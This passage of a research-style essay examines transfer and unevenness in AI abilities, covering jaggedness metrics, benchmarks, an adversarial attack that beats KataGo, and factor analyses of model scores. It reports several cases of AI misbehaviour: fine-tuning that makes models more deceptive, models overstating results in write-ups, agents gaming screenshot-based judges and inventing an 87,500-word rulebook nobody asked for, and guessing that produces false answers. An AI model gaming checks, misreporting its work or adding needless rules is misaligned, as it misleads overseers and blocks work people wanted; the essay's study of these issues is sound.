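A model that went from misbehaving 10 percent of the time to 55 percent would score 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for the worst model to 0.001 for the best. In six of the eight models, the average score on three tests of ability changed by less than two points. The other two, including the worst-behaved model, lost about six points, so some of that model's apparent misbehaviour may have been incompetence.

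The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but this may not mean newer models are safer. The fine-tuning method left a large part of the best one's network untouched, and the other still became much more deceptive.

None of these examples was meant to teach a useful skill, so they don't directly compare how far skills and dispositions spread. A better test would teach a model a new skill and a bad disposition with the same number of examples and measure which spread further. There is still good reason to expect that the disposition would. A model that has read thousands of villains' speeches can already talk like a villain on any subject, so fine-tuning only has to make it more likely to do so. To become good at organic chemistry, the model has to learn material it doesn't already know.

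This is also the best explanation of why training on puzzles helped with mathematics. Checking one's work is a disposition too, and a model that starts doing it on puzzles can do it in any domain.

### Where the comparison with people holds

In both people and AI systems, specific knowledge mostly helps only on tasks that use it, and the benefits of practice shrink as tasks become less alike. Both sometimes carry over a general habit, such as correcting for low guesses, as Thorndike and Woodworth's best subject did. But the gains are much bigger in AI systems. Chess lessons raised children's mathematics scores by a fraction of a standard deviation at most, while a few hours of training on chat raised a model's score on a programming test from 58 to 82 percent. This may be because the model, unlike most children, had already been trained on millions of pages about programming but never been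 asked to write a program.

Losses are also more common in AI systems than in people. A system's skills all depend on the same numbers, so changing them for one task can make the system worse at another. Shu and Wei's model of training assumes that no step makes any ability worse, but these experiments show that this assumption is often false.

Near transfer is also harder to tell from far transfer in a model trained on most of the internet, because pretraining can connect almost any two tasks. For example, someone has surely written about using probability in contract disputes. If mathematics practice makes a model better at contracts, the model may be using a connection it learned from such texts, even though the improvement may look like far transfer.

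Pretraining could also hide far transfer by making it look like near transfer, or like no transfer at all. If reading about chess made a model slightly better at predicting legal arguments, we would credit the legal arguments it had also read. Between about 2022 and 2024, several groups tested for such effects by pretraining models with and without computer code, and reported that code improved reasoning in ordinary English. This was the right kind of experiment, but the models were small by today's standards, and a lot of code comes with explanations in English, which may account for some of the improvement. Developers now routinely include code in pretraining data.

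To settle the question for a large model, someone would have to pretrain it twice, once with everything about law removed. That would be very expensive, and the removal would be difficult because law turns up in novels, newspapers and everyday conversation. For a domain like law, the answer may not matter much, because developers can leave the legal texts in. It matters more for things that nobody has written down. A model has no existing knowledge of these for training on puzzles or mathematics to bring out, and the results on logic and tables suggest that it would need to practice them directly.

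## How far current AI systems are ahead of people and behind them

Current AI systems are clearly uneven compared with people. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That same month, Mollick still had to tell Anthropic's newest public model that its work was too long or too dull. It's harder to say how uneven these systems are, because we have no common scale for comparing a proof with a dull website.

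### A common scale for different tasks

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed one. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model's score on each task with the scores of a group of people:

*z* = (model's score − people's average score) / (standard deviation of people's scores)

If people's scores follow a bell curve, a model with a *z* of 1 beats about 84 percent of them. On some tasks a model may be absurdly far ahead, so Morris and colleagues clip *z* at a limit. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

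*J* = √(average of (*z* − *m*)² over all the tasks)

where *m* is the model's average clipped score. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin at everything.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. The last column of the table below extends their example to a system with full marks.

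| | People's average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025, out of 15) | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 | 15, *z* = 2.50 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 | 100%, *z* = 1.57 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two *z* scores. For Gemini 3 Pro that is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. Morris and colleagues take the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 as a sign that Gemini's abilities became smoother.

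The last column is a reason to be careful with that conclusion. Even a perfect system gets an index of 0.47, because full marks in mathematics are further above the human average than full marks on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro also had almost no room left to improve on the mathematics test, which has a maximum score of 15, so its mathematical ability could have improved a lot while the index fell.

Harder tests would raise that ceiling, but clipping the scores imposes another. Suppose a system is 3 standard deviations ahead of people in law and 30 ahead in mathematics. Clipping at 3 makes the two scores equal, so the index is 0, which indicates a perfectly smooth profile. Without clipping, the index would be 13.5. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level, such as the top 1 percent. A limit like that works for finding where a model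 falls behind people, but it removes most of the information about how far ahead the model is.

The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics scores come from students who had to qualify for the AIME, while the puzzle scores come from ordinary adults recruited online. If ordinary adults had taken both tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably have reached the limit of 3, making its index about 2.0.

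Users may also find a model less reliable than they would expect from its average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with gaps between them where the model has to guess. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance over long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Similarly, if users' questions are spread evenly across the whole range, more of them fall into a model's large gaps because those gaps cover more of the range. People who learn where the gaps are can avoid some of them.

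### The consultants' experiment

Mollick's *Co-Existence* (2026) describes the jagged frontier as a wall on a map where tasks further from the centre are harder for people. Everything AI can do well lies inside the wall, which bends in and out instead of forming a circle.

The phrase comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. About half worked on 18 small tasks for a fictional shoe company, such as thinking up new products and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster, and scored around 40 percent higher on quality than those without AI.

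The other half had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but details in the interviews pointed to another. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with GPT-4.

Both tasks were ordinary consulting work, and the second didn't look any harder for a machine, but the researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that professionals don't reliably notice them, but it can't show how common they are. It also measured people working with AI, so some of the drop in performance came from consultants trusting a plausible answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the part of the study that has held up best is its picture of AI ability as uneven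 across tasks that seem equally hard.

### Mathematics and programming

AI's clearest lead over people today is in solving open mathematical problems. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt noted that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier and were now settling major open questions on their own.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at hunting for counterexamples, where a lucky find can settle a question without much theory. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human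 results of the past decade.

Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, so the count doesn't measure what AI can do alone. It also covers only one part of mathematics, which is solving problems that someone has already thought of, stated precisely and persuaded others to care about.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports that AI can often do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, yet it makes dynomight only about 50 percent more productive. Doing math also includes coming up with ideas for theorems, writing things down and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI is still pretty bad at some of this. If AI did part of the job instantly and left the rest unchanged, a 50 percent gain would mean that this part used to take a third of the time. Dynomight also wants to understand the results,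 which takes a person time however good the AI is, so the limited gain isn't due only to what AI does badly.

Programming shows a similar split. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults, and automatic tests check the repairs. VentureBeat, summarising Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the success rate rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a year. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether models can write changes that a project's maintainers would accept. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, automatic tests and a language model grade its 132 tasks, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's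 comparison.

So the best models pass nearly all the tests on one benchmark but produce acceptable work only about half the time on the other, FrontierCode. FrontierCode's tasks may be harder, though. Without scores from professional programmers on the same 132 tasks, nobody can tell whether 49.1 percent is above or below human level.

There is little doubt that current AI systems are ahead of people in how much they can produce. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* that an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents worked on it for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen. No single programmer could write that much in eight days, though a prototype is far from a system people could depend on.

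### Unknown facts and clock faces

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, also measures how they respond to questions they can't answer. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions. The firm counts the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and the *hallucination rate* is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

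A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many false answers. Suppose one model answers 2,700 of 3,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest, which makes 177 wrong answers. Another answers only 1,500 correctly but guesses wrong on 11 percent of the rest, which makes 165. The first model gives far more correct answers and about as many wrong ones, but it is less likely to warn users when it can't answer a question correctly.

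Training may explain some of this guessing. If a model earns points only for correct final answers, it will score higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know." Developers can change that by taking points away for wrong answers, and Argon's low rate suggests that language models can avoid guessing. The test has no human scores either. Experts also bluff, and it would be useful to know how often.

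Reading a clock is, or at least was, a better example of something AI systems do worse than people. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. According to VentureBeat's summary of the AI Index, people got about 90 percent of the questions right, while Google's Gemini Deep Think got 50.1 percent. When researchers trained models on 5,000 computer-generated clocks, the models got better at familiar designs but not at clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

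The AI Index scores describe AI in early 2026. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to whether the models of December 2026 can tell the time. A closely related weakness did last well into the year. In August, AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reported that a Fable model still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. Using clocks as proof that AI lacks some basic human ability would require running the test again on current models.

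### Inventing a training method

Some people expect AI systems to repair their own weak areas, but to do that the systems need to be good at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of one difficult part of that research. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

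The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models already knew about the technique and did better, but they still didn't fully solve the task, so their difficulty can't have been only a lack of the right idea.

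This comparison set a high standard for the models because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already worked. Nobody knows how many other human teams had spent similar sums on ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have got 15 percent of the way, or nowhere. The test also covers only one invention. It is good evidence that these models weren't superhuman at inventing training methods, but weak evidence that they were worse than an average researcher.

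AI seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that research work done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

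Both findings can be right. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Such agents could double a laboratory's pace even if they never had an important idea of their own.

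### Taste and judgement

Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on jobs from several domains before its public release and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Matching most experts is a lower standard than being superhuman.

In one trial he asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard, with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, into a games console. As far as he could tell, no instructions for this existed. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys, and wrote six games that ran on the first attempt.

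In another trial, he asked for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the contracts went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the trial before the model tried to run the business, so the trial didn't show whether it could.

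The model's failures were of a different kind. When Mollick complained that the website about Auden's course was a slog, the model turned it into a children's game with bells to ring. It also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. When it wrote an academic research paper as a trial, the paper at first seemed better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the model answered each criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

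Mollick's largest trial also went wrong. According to 新智元, he had teams of agents build imaginary 3D worlds, and they made 328 in two days. The quality varied, and three teams separately built a whirlwind of animals (reindeer, manta rays and storks). He told them to stop making new worlds and polish the ones they had.

To judge "polish", the agents required each new version of a world to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges, who looked at 12 test screenshots. Teams soon began to improve only what appeared in those screenshots. The lead agent banned this and brought in stricter rules, and by the next morning there was an 84-section rulebook that Mollick hadn't asked for. The agents added a rule for every new problem, and after 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words. By then, approving a world took most of a day, and output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a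 day to about ten.

Mollick then had Fable 5.2 set up a separate team to act as management consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output went back above 30 worlds a day with most of the quality checks still in place.

Nearly every project had AI critics or fact-checkers, which found many errors, but none checked whether the project as a whole had become too long, too repetitive or no fun. Yet once Mollick pointed out the problems with the Auden website, the model fixed each of them in minutes.

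One person ran these trials and judged the results by his own taste, with no human team doing the same jobs for comparison. "Polish" was also a vague instruction. Plenty of well-regarded companies have created too many rules after a similar order from the top, and Mollick points out that many people would fail a test of general intelligence if creating a bureaucracy counted as failing. A more informative test would give the same brief to several experienced human teams and count how many noticed the problem without help.

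### Losing at Go to a bad player

AI can have weaknesses even within a domain where it is superhuman. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, easily beats the best human players. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program loses to human amateurs, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

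Its best-known trick is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses a huge group of stones. People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program without a computer's help during play.

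KataGo's developers responded by adding positions like these to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others: many rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses worked against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

KataGo originally had this weakness because neither side tried the trick when it played itself, so it got almost no feedback on such positions. Bhatia's sliding-puzzle model failed on nearly finished boards for a similar reason. The failed repairs are harder to explain, because by then KataGo had encountered many rings. It seems to have learned which particular shapes are dangerous without learning the general rule that a group with no way out is lost, which a human beginner can understand.

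The attackers could play a vast number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. No one has ever had that advantage over a human champion, and a champion who couldn't learn between games might have weaknesses too. Still, ordinary players judge the ring position correctly, and KataGo did not. KataGo is superhuman at beating people who play normal Go, but it doesn't judge every position better than people do.

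### How the predictions from feedback have fared

AI's large lead in mathematics is what the theory about feedback predicts. But the lead is a weak test of the theory, because Karpathy and others proposed it after seeing models improve fastest in mathematics and programming.

Later results are more informative, and some of them fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company. Fable is ahead on most benchmarks, sometimes by a lot. Opus leads slightly on two benchmarks where a judge assesses a finished piece of office work, and Mowshowitz also prefers it for editing. One of the two, AA-Briefcase, scores the quality of analysis and presentation as well as success at the task. Mollick's trials also fit, since it is much easier for a computer to check whether a game runs than whether a website is tedious.

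However, Fable also made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge the results of real freelance projects. This counts against a simple version of the theory. But a computer can check many parts of freelance work, such as whether a file opens or a program runs, and better scores on those parts might explain the gain.

The theory fails more clearly on clock reading. A computer can draw any number of clocks and label each with the correct time, so this should have been among the first skills AI mastered. Perhaps developers hadn't trained for it because few customers need an AI to read a clock. If so, feedback helps only when developers use it, and the theory needs to predict what they will choose to train. But the experiment with 5,000 artificial clocks and the repairs to KataGo both suggest that even training with reliable feedback may not improve performance far beyond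 the training examples.

The results on AI research only partly fit the theory. Where experiments are expensive, the theory predicts that AI will analyze and plan well but progress only as fast as the experiments allow. In Epoch AI's test, the models had a fair budget for experiments and still made little progress, which suggests that their planning was also weak. They also exaggerated in their write-ups, which doesn't suggest strong analysis.

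The theory predicts that AI will improve slowly at physical work, but this may turn out to be another wrong prediction. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it never trained for. On RoboDojo, which simulates a two-armed robot, it beat most of the AI systems built specifically for robots. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to beat generalists, so they presumably would not have predicted this result.

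But those comparisons are between machines, and a large improvement can still leave a system well behind people. Anthropic's demonstrations, for example, include unscrewing a bottle cap, which most children can do. A simulator also gives quick, automatic feedback, which a hospital ward or a repair shop doesn't. A proper test of the prediction would have robots and experienced mechanics work on the same old machines.

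Evidence is even scarcer for work where everyone gets poor feedback, such as hiring or parole decisions. If the theory is right, AI should be about as good as experts at this work, or modestly better. Mollick's business plan roughly belongs in this group, and the verdict that it was "as good as a strong student team" is consistent with the theory. But that verdict was one professor's opinion, and the model's own estimate of the plan's chance of success was 20 to 40 percent.

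## Whether AI abilities rise together

When a new AI model is better than the last one at mathematics, it is usually better at programming, science questions and office work too. This seems to support the view that superhuman ability will spread, but scores can rise together for several reasons, some of which would leave AI as uneven as before.

### Models as test-takers

Researchers look for a general factor in AI the same way they do in people, but with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They make a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single factor will account for most of the variance in the table.

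Early studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Later estimates of its size differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts it at 66 percent of the variance, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts it at 85 percent. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced a set of standard benchmarks to a few combined scores and used them to predict how models would perform on other tasks.

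The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades working out which tests cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI goes a step further with its overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number even though no two models have taken exactly the same tests. Its method, which it first described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), comes from school examinations, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. The core of it is a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

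predicted score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If *α* is 0.1, a model should score 73 percent when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty and 88 percent when it is 20 points above. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

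The formula has only one *C* for each model, so it can fit well only if a single number largely describes a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it does fit well. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in programming is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another programming test.

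These comparisons are between models, though, and the same scale would describe people poorly. Most adults find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

The index also can't show whether AI is improving faster in some domains than in others. It has separate scores for particular domains, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the main index. If AI were improving twice as fast in mathematics as in software, the long-run trends in the two scores would still look the same.

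### What the main factor leaves out

Epoch AI also ran an analysis that didn't assume a single dimension. The main factor accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. A second factor was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

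Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on many kinds of tasks, so a developer who raises it gets improvement everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. The Claude factor is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this did not also make its models outstanding at mathematics. Some of this difference lasted into 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

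Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. All the benchmarks counted positively towards the first factor. The second factor had programming and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Four of the five models at the programming end were Claude models.

They report that these two factors explain over 90 percent of the variance, but the small amount of data makes this figure less impressive. Fewer than a quarter of the cells in their table contain a score, so they had to calculate the figure from small blocks with no gaps. One block had 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the top two factors would explain at least 40 percent of the variance in that block even if the scores were random.

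Their prediction test is better evidence. They hid known scores and used the two factors to predict them. From a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted its scores on the others with a typical error of about four percentage points. If models had many unrelated strengths and weaknesses, five results couldn't predict the others so accurately.

### Why almost any set of models would show a factor

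Suppose someone measured the height and vocabulary of children aged 4 to 14. The two would be strongly correlated, because older children are taller and know more words. This would not show that height and vocabulary depend on one underlying ability, and most of the correlation would disappear among children of the same age.

AI models differ from one another at least as much as these children do. The models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table range from about one billion parameters to 1.6 trillion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest on the main factor, and two tiny models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, score lowest. Tiny models do worse at nearly everything, so including a few makes the factor look stronger.

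Krakauer tried to correct for the models' age. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer then estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date, and analyzed only how far each model was above or below that trend. The factor's share fell to 77 percent, which is still large, so release date can't be the whole explanation. But the correction doesn't account for model size, and developers often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month.

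Developers also use the same well-known benchmarks to decide what to improve, and a company that can afford to work on all of them will raise all its scores together. Epoch AI warns that this can make its index overestimate some models, and that developers who publish their models' weights may target these benchmarks more than other developers do.

Finally, AI models are less independent of one another than unrelated people are. They learn from much of the same text, use similar designs, and are often derived from one another. The 84 models Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied came from only 13 developers, and 20 were from OpenAI. They therefore provide less evidence about whether AI abilities rise together than 84 unrelated models would.

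These problems can also make a factor seem to be breaking up when it isn't. Krakauer argues that the main factor has weakened, since it explains 92 percent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. But the first group has only eight models and the second has four. By the later period, the best models were also close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain. When Krakauer added the models one by one instead of splitting them into periods, the factor explained more than 90 percent of the variance on the same four benchmarks throughout.

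### Tests on which models disagree

A factor can only reflect the abilities that somebody has tested. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted almost 16,000 papers on language models by the abilities they studied. Reasoning and language understanding each featured in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 kinds of ability featured in fewer than 2 percent. If most benchmarks test some form of reasoning, it's not surprising that their scores correlate.

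Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. Scores on one of these, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on the standard benchmarks.

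With ten models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models' average scores across all the psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their scores on the standard benchmarks, so most of the unfamiliar material followed the general pattern. In a more telling comparison with 11 people, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. The other models' scores tended to be unrelated to how hard people found each version, or to be higher on the versions people found harder. Different tests can therefore rank the models in much the same order even when the models' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's.

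The largest study to find weak links between abilities is *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 304 models, including some from outside China, on Chinese-language questions covering 22 kinds of ability. The average correlation between abilities was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that all the abilities ranked the models identically and 0 that they were unrelated on average. The paper reports this as an *anisotropy index* of 0.74, which is 1 minus the average correlation. Professional subjects such as law and medicine correlated moderately with one another (0.54 to 0.61), but their correlation with general reasoning and language was only 0.26.

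This is much lower than Epoch AI's figures, but it is still consistent with a general factor. The formula for human tests implies that 22 abilities with an average correlation of 0.26 would share a factor that explains about 29 percent of the variance. If the abilities were unrelated, the figure would be under 5 percent. For human test scores it is usually 40 to 60 percent, so these models look more specialised than people, but their skills look far from independent.

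Some of the low correlation may come from how the team tested the models. Systems built to work as agents scored 74.8 on using tools, while commercial models scored 62.4. The team attributes this gap mainly to the format of the tests, which the agent systems had trained on. The unevenness also had a fairly small practical effect. When the team changed the weight of each ability in the total score, the average model moved by at most 11 places in a table of 304.

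### Rising together without evening out

Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can't detect a weakness that they all share. This limitation matters more for the question of superhuman AI than any problem with the samples.

Suppose model A is 1 standard deviation above the human average on one task and 2 below it on another. Its successor is 3 above average on the first task and exactly average on the second. Both abilities have risen by 2 standard deviations, as a believer in a single general ability would expect. But the gap between them is still 3 standard deviations, so the successor is just as uneven, and both models score 1.5 on the jaggedness index without clipping.

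The next model could continue this pattern, or the weaker ability could start to rise faster or slower than the stronger one. The table shows three ways a series of three models might develop, with abilities measured in standard deviations from the human average.

| What happens | Stronger task | Weaker task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker task catches up | +1, +3, +5 | −2, +1.5, +5 | 3, 1.5, 0 |
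| The gap stays the same | +1, +3, +5 | −2, 0, +2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| The gap grows | +1, +3, +5 | −2, −1.5, −1 | 3, 4.5, 6 |

In each row, the correlation between the two tasks is 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variance. A study could therefore find a perfect general factor whether AI was about to become superhuman at everything or its weaker abilities were falling further behind its best ones with each new model.

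There is some evidence that models share weaknesses. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tested three Google and three OpenAI systems on about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models had rated, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability every question demanded. A statistical model then estimated how demanding a question each system could handle in each of eight groups of abilities.

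The six systems had similar profiles. All did best on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning, reasoning about actions and objects, and tracking objects that are out of sight. Several of the systems were small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, so it isn't clear that the leading models of late 2026 would have the same profile.

It is also hard to tell how severe these weaknesses are. The systems correctly answered 57 percent of the questions that involved planning and 59 percent of those that involved factual knowledge, so the large gap in the estimates comes mainly from the difficulty ratings and the statistical model. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a rating of 4 for planning means the same as a 4 for knowledge, and they had no human scores for comparison. They do show fairly well that the systems resemble one another, as we would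 expect if developers train similar networks on similar data.

### How long a task AI can do in each domain

METR uses human working time as a common unit for measuring AI ability in different domains. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully in 50% of attempts. The model itself usually finishes much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

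METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks with data on self-driving cars. In software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the best models of the time had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

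Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and both double every four months. Computer use needs about 5.6 doublings to reach 100 minutes, which takes nearly two years. That matches METR's estimate of the delay. By then the software horizon has also grown 50-fold, so the two abilities rise together but computer use stays nearly two years behind.

Self-driving improved more slowly, with its horizon growing by only about 50 percent a year (0.6 doublings). A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so at those rates the ratio between the two would increase more than fivefold each year. METR used a different method for self-driving, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference in speed is large.

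METR treats all these estimates as noisy. It had very few domains with short horizons and couldn't tell whether such domains would eventually catch up or stagnate. Some of the delay may also have had a simple cause. On one computer-use benchmark, its creators traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem developers might fix suddenly.

In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's main measurements, which mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have reached the limit of its tests. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still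 describes AI as jagged and predicts that horizons for economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude. But researchers can't tell whether other domains are catching up with the strongest one unless they can measure how far ahead it is.

### Are the weak areas catching up?

Two results from Google's models suggest that some weak areas can improve a lot. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scores on a set of visual puzzles rose from well below the human average to above it. In Prunty and colleagues' study, the newer Gemini models differed little from the other systems in knowledge and language, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost two steps ahead of every other system on the difficulty scale for planning, one of the weaknesses the systems had shared. Reasoning about objects and keeping track of them remained among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities.

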